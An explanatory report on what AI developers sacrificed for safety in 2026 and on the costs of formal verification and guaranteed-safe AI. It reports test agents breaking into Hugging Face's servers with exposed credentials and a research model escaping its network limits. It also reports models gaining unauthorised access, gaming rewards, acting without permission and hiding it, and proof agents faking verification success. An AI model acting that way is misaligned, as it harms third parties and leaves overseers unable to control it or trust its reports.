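The largest sacrifices of time followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the events. The test measured how well models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck, mostly on those tasks, left one another messages in a shared store of software packages, used the store to reach the internet and searched other companies' systems for help with the test. They then used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to take control of Hugging Face servers. OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

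Anthropic found similar problems on a smaller scale. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work. Anthropic had already slowed some of its work in the spring.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments (practice tasks) used in reinforcement learning | About a month | Environments had to pass a new review before returning |
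| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Resumed on a smaller scale under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
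| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Release plan dropped |

Most of these pauses were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while OpenAI held back its largest run. If that hold began after OpenAI traced the break-in, it lasted less than six weeks. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says Anthropic's pause looks smaller than OpenAI's, but a much greater sacrifice than Anthropic's pause in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's freeze in April stopped changes to the training environments, which is not the same as stopping training.

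Anthropic also gave up staff time for safety. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring and paused most new product features. In February it had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began gaming its rewards. The commercial benefits of some of this work probably make up for what Anthropic gave up. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the resulting model would attack simulated outside systems to score well, and few customers would want such a product.

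The September pause began after another escape. A research model that should have had no internet access exploited an error in network settings and got answers from a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

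During its 11-day pause in training, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI closed these routes before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause may still have been too short. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them that it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

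### A model that stayed on the shelf

OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product for safety. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it sometimes acted without permission and was not always honest about what it had done. The model was not involved in the September escape.

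Mint reports that the new model was less "lazy", or less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and more confidence that the model would stay within its authority. Customers want persistent agents, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were persistent too. Because persistence makes a model both more useful and more dangerous in this case, better engineering may not eliminate the alignment tax.

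OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, however, so it lost only the value the upgrade would have added. A developer that switched to a much weaker kind of AI would lose most of the value of its current model as well as that of the upgrade.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In the same year, Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have required a much larger sacrifice. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks, though these may not include an equally strict promise.

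Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains the pledge. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety plans and risk reports. The change was driven by a worry that also appears in the racing models, that a careful developer that stops alone may hand its lead to a careless one. A strict pledge also gives a company a reason to decide that its model has not reached the dangerous level.

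Anthropic froze its training environments about two months after the change and paused some of them in the summer, even though no pledge like the old one was in force. These pauses count against reading the change as proof that voluntary restraint collapses as soon as it becomes burdensome. But they were for repairs that Anthropic's engineers knew how to begin and expected to finish. The old pledge could have required the company to wait indefinitely for safeguards that nobody had invented, whatever its rivals did. Waiting for a moonshot would be much more like that indefinite wait.

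### How much are developers willing to pay?

One explanation is that developers make sacrifices for safety when harm falls on them. An OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage, after which the company removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the software store and restarted its tests within days. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board, so they may have misjudged the problem rather than ignored it. OpenAI paused training only after the agents had attacked another company. By late September, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without more safeguards, and the company was apologising to Australia because its models had accessed government websites without permission.

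Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies its summer measures were simply a reaction to the breach, though a company would probably say that whether or not it was true. Better evidence is that developers also acted when there was no outside victim. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra because early tests suggested the model might be dangerous in cyberattacks, possibly the first time a frontier developer had done so for that reason. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and Anthropic's measures in February and April came before its incidents. Developers do not always wait for harm to others before they act, but such harm, and the trouble it brings, seems to make them act faster and stop more.

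The other explanation is that developers accept only small sacrifices for safety, such as a few weeks' delay or a few percent more computation. This fits the delays well but slightly understates the computation, since both companies have accepted overheads of around a fifth on at least part of their work. Even that is equivalent to only a few weeks' delay.

A moonshot could require developers to give up far more than they do now. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning total 25 days, whereas a safer system that needed ten times as much computation would be roughly a year late. The ten-year safe path that Dalrymple hopes for is almost 150 times as long as those pauses, and developers would earn far less during those ten years.

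These comparisons probably understate how much a developer could give up for safety, because no company has yet had to decide whether to accept a year's delay in exchange for a system with a convincing safety guarantee. The pauses show what OpenAI and Anthropic gave up for better monitoring and stronger barriers around the same kind of AI, and they might give up much more for a guarantee. However, the two companies paused at roughly the same time in the summer, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. Anthropic says it would welcome a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of the whole industry, which suggests that it does not expect any company to accept a long delay on its own.

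Developers may be more willing to fund a moonshot than to adopt its result. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the "moonshot R&D projects" planned in its safety roadmap. Such a project takes some researchers and computers and can run alongside the company's normal business, whereas adopting a new basis for AI would put that business at risk. The classifiers suggest that adoption is easier when a system's first version is only moderately expensive, because a company can start using it and then has a strong reason to make it cheaper. If the first version were a hundred times too expensive, someone else would have to pay to make it cheaper before companies adopted it.

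## What has formal verification cost in ordinary software, and is AI making it cheaper?

Guaranteed-safe AI depends on formal verification, which engineers have used on ordinary software for decades. Figures published by several teams show that proving a program correct has been expensive for its builders, but that a verified program can run almost as fast as an unverified one. Since 2025, AI has made proofs much cheaper to write, though somebody still has to decide what to prove.

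### How engineers make a verified program

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI can write verified programs, includes a simple example of a specification for bank accounts. For every ledger and every account number not yet in it, an account created with that number must start with a balance of zero. An engineer could test the code on a thousand ledgers and miss one where it fails, whereas a proof covers every possible ledger.

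The program that checks the proof has a small core that experts can examine closely, so nobody needs to trust the proof's author. But the specification can still be wrong. On its own, the specification above would permit code that sets up the new account correctly but empties all the others.

### What seL4 cost to build

One of the best-documented cases is seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small version of the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and a correctness proof of about 200,000 lines. Design and coding took about 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself. The team expected a second kernel built the same way to take 8 person-years, including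 the proof, which is twice what a standard estimating tool gives for a conventional kernel of this size.

In a 2009 presentation, NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, put the cost at $6 million. This implies roughly $250,000 per person-year, which gives the following comparison:

| Way of building an 8,700-line kernel | Person-years | Total cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
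| Conventional engineering (estimate) | 4 | $1 million | $115 |
| seL4, including new proof tools | 22 | $6 million | $690 |
| A second kernel by the same method (forecast) | 8 | $2 million | $230 |
| High-assurance certification (industry rule of thumb) | not given | $87 million | $10,000 |

The last row refers to EAL6, a demanding level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products. Klein and colleagues argue that their proof gives far more assurance for much less money. The comparison somewhat overstates seL4's advantage, because the $87 million is a rule-of-thumb estimate, not an amount anyone paid, and a buyer whose rules require a certificate would still need one. seL4 cost about six times as much as conventional engineering.

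Verification uncovered 144 defects in seL4's C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had already uncovered. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, and the team had to assume that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

Changing a verified program can also take a lot of work. The seL4 team added one simple function in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that much of the existing proof relied on. A company that redesigned its product every few months would have to do this kind of work repeatedly.

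### What verified software costs to run

The checker examines a proof before release, so the proof takes no computing time when the program runs. Verified software is slower only if its builders simplify the code to make the proof easier. This was once a serious problem. Klein and colleagues report that in the 1970s such simplifications made a kernel at UCLA about ten times slower.

The seL4 team largely avoided a loss of speed. The most important measure of a microkernel's speed is how quickly one program can send a message to another. This took 224 processor cycles on seL4, while a similar kernel on the same hardware took 206 with hand-written assembly code and 756 with ordinary C. In 2009 the team had not yet verified the fast version of seL4's messaging code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* later reported that verification, along with a proof that the compiled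 program matches the C code.

CompCert, a verified compiler, shows a similar pattern. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and CompCert comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that it took about three person-years. He compared it with GCC, a widely used conventional compiler, on a small set of test programs. CompCert's output was on average 12% slower than GCC's at a common level of optimisation, and more than twice as fast as GCC's with optimisation turned off. Monniaux (2023), in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, tested an improved version on one ARM processor. Its output needed on average 10% more cycles than optimised GCC's, but individual results ranged from 23% fewer to 87% more.

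Whether CompCert has the equivalent of an alignment tax depends on what its users would otherwise do. Leroy notes that some makers of safety-critical software turn optimisation off and inspect the compiler's output by hand, because they cannot fully trust the compiler. CompCert could double the speed of their programs, so for them the tax is negative. A company that already trusts GCC would give up about 10% in speed for protection against a rare kind of fault.

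In both cases the builder pays for the proof and the user pays little or nothing. If a million devices ran seL4, its $6 million cost would be $6 per device. Users don't have to pay even that, because a research centre has already done the work. This is encouraging for alignment moonshots, because a government or charity could pay a large development tax once, whereas a performance tax falls on every user for as long as they use the system.

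### How well AI writes proofs

AI is well suited to writing proofs because its mistakes do little harm if a reliable checker tests each proof. CompCert already used this idea for one difficult step, choosing which processor register should hold each variable. Unverified code finds an assignment, and a small verified program confirms that no two variables conflict.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested whether language models could write code and prove that it meets a given formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. Dafny leaves much more of the proof to automatic solvers than Lean does. On verification alone in Dafny, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

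Larger programs are harder to verify because their parts depend on one another. Ye and colleagues gave AI agents 43 multi-module projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 of the projects, and 10 were not completed by any agent. The agents tended to work on each proof separately, although they needed to build up a shared library of intermediate results. They also sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. This is a reasonable way to get a proof, but if the specification doesn't cover speed, it could bring back the old problem of slow verified programs.

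### An operating system verified in 102 days

The most impressive result so far is much larger than these benchmark tasks. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code were not written with verification in mind. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of specifications and proofs, and other tools generated another 330,000. The main theorem concerns what a user sees. For example, if the user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors, even if the power fails and returns in the meantime.

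The work took 102 days, which is less than one person-year even if both researchers worked every day. The part of the proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, and the whole proof took 20. At $250,000 per person-year, the labour for the xv6 proof cost less than $40 per line of the kernel, compared with about $575 for seL4. The two results are not equivalent, because the xv6 proof deals with several processors working at once and with the exact behaviour of the hardware, which the seL4 proof did not. But the xv6 proof does not show that the system will ever produce any output, or that one program cannot leak data to another.

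The AI cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers, but this probably understates the price of the computation. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), which describes a 1,938-line proof that cost $139, gives the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $25 per million written. At those rates, the xv6 project's output and newly read input would have cost about $18,000, not counting the 172 billion tokens that the agents reread from a cache. That is still far less than the labour it replaced would have cost.

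The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half no longer than 13 words. Many simply told an agent to finish a certain proof, but the researchers did most of the difficult thinking in the longer ones. Agents were good at proving well-stated claims but bad at choosing the concepts to state them in. For instance, agents described the file system in terms of raw disk blocks and got stuck until the researchers made them define files and directories. Three parts of the kernel needed three attempts each, and agents sometimes worked for days without getting closer to a proof. A less experienced team might have taken much longer.

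Smaller projects report similar savings:

- Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes how AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software at secunet, a German company. For one encryption scheme, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of a junior developer's work. Philipp puts the saving at 20 to 40 times, but calls this single comparison illustrative. Much of the collection has a proof only that it will not fail while running, and not that it computes the right answer.
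- Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, got a 7,800-line proof from an AI agent in about 96 hours. Experts had needed several months for a similar proof. The agent used theirs as a template, so it had an easier task.
- *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested AI on existing theorems about seL4. The system proved theorems that account for 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. When it could start from part of a human proof, it saved an estimated 71% of the human effort.

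AI also makes it easier to keep a proof up to date. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the xv6 code 26 times during the project, and any change can break proofs throughout the kernel by moving instructions. The agents typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes, and the slowest repair took about 12 hours. Most of these changes were minor, so they do not show how agents would handle a redesign like the one that took the seL4 team a person-year.

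### Could proof become nearly free?

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives the optimistic case. If an AI agent supplies 5,000 lines of code with a proof, people can skip reading the code and check only that a specification of perhaps 25 lines describes what they want.

The xv6 project suggests that this ratio is far too optimistic for an operating system. To know exactly what its main theorem means, a reader would have to examine 4,627 lines of definitions, equal to about 70% of the kernel's length, and a 21,212-line model of the processor. Much of this describes hardware and could be reused in other projects, but 1,591 lines describe what the system should do and are specific to xv6. Specifications will be much shorter for something like a sorting function, where the desired result is simple but the method is complicated.

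Making proofs easier reduces only the proof work. seL4 also needed about 2.2 person-years of design and coding and four months to write the main specification. Without the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4, the project would have taken about 2.5 person-years instead of 13.5, not counting work on its reusable tools. That would have saved more than 80% of the work, but further progress in AI-written proofs could not reduce the remaining 2.5 person-years.

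### The specification bottleneck

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the main difficulty is now checking specifications, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. Even a request to remove duplicates from a list is ambiguous. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Experts can also miss mistakes in a formal specification. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

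Philipp found a more serious case in software for SSH, a protocol for secure connections. An AI agent put two pieces of data in the wrong order when it computed the encryption keys. Nobody had specified the order, so the code passed every proof. Even the initial connection seemed to work. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent implementation of SSH.

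AI can also write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that does so for about $0.62 per program, whereas specifying and verifying one real parser by hand took five months. A generated specification may still be wrong, but software can help people notice. Lahiri reports a study of TiCoder, which finds inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and has the user pick the correct result. With TiCoder, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, up from 40% without it. The tasks were small benchmark problems, so the improvement may not carry over to an operating system.

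Making proofs easier to attempt also helps expose some bad specifications. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 500 changes in the specifications, roughly half of them because of bugs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked agents to prove specifications they doubted, expecting the proofs to fail, because the failures showed where the problems were. This works when a specification contradicts the code or another specification, but it would not have caught the SSH mistake, where a requirement was missing.

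People also have to check that the agents have proved the right thing. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete a proof, it told the verifier to assume the missing facts and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents excluded parts of the code from verification instead. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes an automatic audit that checks whether an agent has altered the claim or bypassed the proof, but its developers have not yet verified the audit program.

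An audit of this kind can miss a claim that is true but useless. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers learned that their crash-recovery theorem assumed a fresh copy of the original disk at every restart, so it did not show whether a user's files would survive. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They have since corrected the theorem.

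Specifications also have to change as the software does. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that revising them was the slowest part of the work, because strengthening one function's specification could require changes in many other files. Lahiri lists updating specifications as an open problem, because people who request a change to a program usually don't state which existing behaviours should stay the same.

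The assumptions about the outside world need checking too. The xv6 researchers had the unusual advantage of a precise processor model already published by the organisation that maintains the processor standard. They still found a bug in it, and they had to write their own models of the memory and devices. In 77 tests comparing the complete model with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, they found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model had assumed that a disk always carries out requests in the order it receives them. The emulated disk did not, so the researchers had to correct the model and revise part of the proof.

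## What penalty would a guaranteed-safe AI system carry?

A guaranteed-safe AI system needs a model of whatever part of the world it can affect. That is usually far more than the hardware the xv6 researchers had to describe, and in most cases nobody has written such a model. No such system has been finished, so nobody can measure the total penalty. But the proposed designs are specific enough to show where penalties would arise, and researchers have measured some of these penalties on much smaller networks.

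### How strong is the guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component of their framework by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

- World models range from none at all, through a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, to causal models that experts have fully audited. Higher still are models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Safety specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to state, to a complete description of everything people want.
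- Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. A strong guarantee requires at least a method that can report, after a limited time, how much it has not yet covered.

A system can mix grades, so the operator of an electricity grid could use precise physics for its power lines and a much cruder model for its customers. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe whichever occurs. The operator then does not have to predict what customers will do, but a wider range of behaviours makes it harder to prove that any particular action is safe.

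The guarantee also weakens over time if the model might be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose a controller acts every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. If ε, the maximum chance of failure per step, is one in 100,000, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure is 99.7% over a day but only 35% over a year. Raising the yearly figure to 90% would require an ε of about one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore mention approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but they require repeated verification work.

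### A gatekeeper for an electricity grid

The gatekeeper that Dalrymple proposed at ARIA uses frontier models to build safer, specialised systems. One of his suggested demonstrations is balancing an electricity grid. The operator has to continuously tell power stations and batteries how much to produce, so that supply matches demand without overloading any lines.

The work starts with the world model and the specification. AI reads engineering drawings, spreadsheets, scientific papers and sensor data, and proposes equations for the lines, generators, batteries and demand. Teams of people audit the equations, because every later proof relies on them, and agree on the specification. One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. A grid operator could set a similar limit for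 blackouts.

Another version of a frontier model then searches for a proof that a particular controller meets the specification. A typical claim in such a proof is that if the grid is in condition A now, the probability of condition B at some later time lies within a certain range. A simple, formally verified checker then confirms the proof.

The controller also starts as a powerful AI model, which developers turn into a network that is easier to verify. They might remove some of its connections or train a smaller network to copy it. When a proof fails, the verifier may find a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, and developers can add that situation to the controller's training.

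Even so, checking every possible situation in advance may take too much computation, because the number of cases can grow exponentially. The system can instead check each action just before taking it. If the check fails, a backup controller takes over. A power grid always needs a controller, so the backup has to keep it running safely in a wider range of conditions. Dalrymple accepts that the backup will perform worse. It might, for example, keep extra power stations running in case they are needed.

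### Which penalties recur?

The penalties fall at different times:

| Penalty | Example on the grid | When it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling and specification | Engineers and AI describe the network, and experts audit the description | Once per domain, plus upkeep |
| Proof search | AI looks for a proof about a new controller | Once per controller, and again after changes |
| Lost ability | A simpler network misses savings that a larger one would find | Every action |
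| Checking during use | A computer verifies each instruction before a power station receives it | Every action |
| Refused actions | The backup takes over because there is no proof | Only when a proof is missing |
| Tasks without a model | The system cannot advise the operator on a dispute with a supplier | The whole value of the task |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a developer could spread most of the cost of some guaranteed-safe approaches over time, because a good specification and proof method can serve many AI systems, while safety tests must be redone for each one. The argument seems right for modelling and partly right for proof search. Grid operators could also share equations for generators and power lines, though each would need data about its own network.

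But sharing does not reduce the penalties that recur with use. Suppose that an unverified AI controller would cut the cost of running the grid by 12%. The verified one cuts it by 10% when it is in control, and its backup saves nothing. If the backup is in control a fifth of the time, the average saving is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. Every year, the operator loses two percentage points of savings because the verified controller's network is simpler and another two because of refusals.

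For a general-purpose product, even the modelling work has to be repeated, because customers use the product in thousands of domains. Some of these may never have a good enough model. Dalrymple looked for early applications where scientists broadly agree on how the system works, measurements are available, and small differences in starting conditions don't make the prediction unreliable. A power grid meets these conditions much better than a conversation does. However, his cooperative equilibrium requires the safe path to keep only about 5% of AI's value for some years, so a gatekeeper without models for most tasks could still meet that requirement if it served enough valuable industries.

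### What certified image classifiers lose

The best measurements of lost ability come from image recognition. A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mistake one object in a picture for another. In certified training, developers train the network so that a verifier can more easily prove that no such change will alter its answer. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds this proof.

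*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six state-of-the-art networks. The permitted change is the maximum change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Test set | Permitted change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
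|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Conventionally trained classifiers commonly reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points when the permitted change is 2, and by almost 40 when it is 8. A system that acted only on proven answers would lose more accuracy. With a permitted change of 8, it would have a correct and proven answer for only about a third of the images.

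Developers may also have to choose a less able network whose proofs finish in time, because a gatekeeper has to refuse even a safe action if the proof is late. With a permitted change of 2, the wide network is more accurate than the standard network on unaltered images but has a lower certified accuracy, perhaps only because its proofs take longer. If the verifier had eventually succeeded on every image where it ran out of time, certified accuracy would have been 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one.

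These percentages do not transfer directly to a frontier model. Resistance to tiny changes in an image is an unusually demanding property, because it has to hold for every combination of changes to thousands of colour values. A grid controller with a few hundred inputs might lose less. But the property is also easy to state, and it concerns only the network's answer. A proof that an AI agent's plan will not injure anyone also has to cover what happens in the world after the network answers.

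### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The 2026 competition gave 13 verification tools 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 1,300 times as many. This comparison makes the tools look more capable than they are, because some of the problems for the largest network allowed changes to only a single pixel, and a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool can verify it.

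Language models are transformers, which are particularly hard to verify. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers used two networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, so GPT-3 is over two million times as large. The benchmark networks were deliberately shallow and narrow, with one of the usual components replaced, and they classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

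A gatekeeper would only need to verify the controller that developers derive from a frontier model, though, not the whole model. The competition included a benchmark of this kind for power grids, with networks of 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. Each network predicts how best to run the grid for a given electricity demand. The verifier tries to prove that, for any demand close to a given pattern, the prediction breaks the grid's rules by no more than a set tolerance. The rules are that power flows balance at every junction, lines do not overload, and generators and voltages stay within their limits.

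This is encouraging for the grid, because a useful controller may need far fewer parameters than a chatbot. But the benchmark is still much easier than the gatekeeper's task. A proof would cover only one moment near one pattern of demand, and the benchmark's changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws. Another benchmark in the competition requires proofs that cover every state a controlled system could be in, but its systems have only two to six variables and its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

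AI may speed up progress here, as it has with proofs about ordinary software. An AI coding agent built Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the competition, in two months. Better tools could lead to fewer refusals and require developers to give up less accuracy, but the verifier will still need computing time for every new proof.

### Networks that people can read

Developers might instead make a network understandable and prove properties of the method it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a possible alternative to a separate world model, but it may be harder. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a method for playing chess well.

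OpenAI has measured the penalty for making networks more readable. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight (a parameter that sets the strength of a connection) is nonzero, which makes it hard to trace how the network reaches an answer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then removed everything a model did not need for a particular simple task.

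One model needed only 12 nodes and nine connections to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. It detected the opening mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and copied that information to the end. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The researchers also learned enough to predict a mistake. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long enough list diluted the signal and made the model close the brackets wrongly.

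Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If computing capacity grows fivefold a year, the formula for delay gives about 2.9 to 4.3 years for training alone. If better algorithms raise the growth to fifteenfold a year, and sparse models benefit equally, the delay falls to 1.7 to 2.6 years. Users would also pay more for every answer because the models take more computation to run.

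Gao and colleagues see considerable room to improve weight-sparse models but think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier ability. They had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models. This makes the method more useful but doesn't change how much computation the models need to run.

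The penalty for a guarantee is probably not a factor of 100 to 1,000. It could be higher, because understanding a circuit doesn't prove that it is safe. It could also be lower, because a verifier may not need a network that people can read, and a specialised controller can be small to begin with. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. This could help researchers examine a narrow behaviour, such as deception, while customers continued to use the faster model. The developer would pay for the extra research and training, but the product's performance would not suffer.

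### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher who helped write the guaranteed-safe framework, has also proposed a different design. Most frontier developers are trying to build agents that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces many of the dangers of AI to this choice and proposes a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. It would help people with research, including AI safety research, and could serve as a guardrail on agents that others build anyway.

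Such a system might reason as in Bengio's related work on world models, which would train a neural network to sample theories about the world in proportion to their probability given the data. If several theories fit the data, the system should keep them all in consideration instead of confidently choosing one. More computation should bring its estimates closer to the correct probabilities, but a limited amount leaves some error, so the assurance is weaker than a proof.

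The likely penalty depends on how people use the system. A company that wants AI to run a project from start to finish would lose most of what it is paying for, because employees would have to carry out each step themselves. A scientist who wants a hypothesis and an honest estimate of its probability might lose very little.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the risk of each action an agent proposed. The penalty would be extra computation and blocked actions, as with Anthropic's classifiers. The computation could be much greater, however, because predicting the effects of a plan is harder than recognising a dangerous request. If one estimate took as much computation as the agent's own reasoning, the overhead would be 100%, or 1,000% if each action needed ten estimates. A developer could reduce this with a first check that takes little computation, as Anthropic did. But the product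 would still include an agent, so its safety would depend on the guardrail catching every dangerous plan.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that its largest problem is the world model, because a proof covers a physical machine only as far as the model describes the machine correctly. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave assurance against some program errors but not against a broken transistor, and it did not guarantee the landing.

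The problem is worse for the threats that worry people most, because these involve human bodies and minds. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a person over years, which is far beyond current biology. Even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough without data on the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this last point, noting that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic because that depends on facts about human cells. They would infer such facts from observations and allow cautiously for what remains uncertain.

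They also answer the general objection by arguing that some useful guarantees are much narrower than the critics assume. A proof that a DNA synthesiser will not make any pathogen on a list does not require a simulation of the human body, though it gives no protection against a pathogen missing from the list. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

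Dalrymple and colleagues' boldest reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, and that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The dangerous AI's knowledge might also take a form that nobody can audit. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest allowing for a range of behaviours.

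Critics also doubt that AI will help with modelling soon enough, since most of its success so far has been in finding proofs. The xv6 project partly supports this view, because people still had to do most of the conceptual work.

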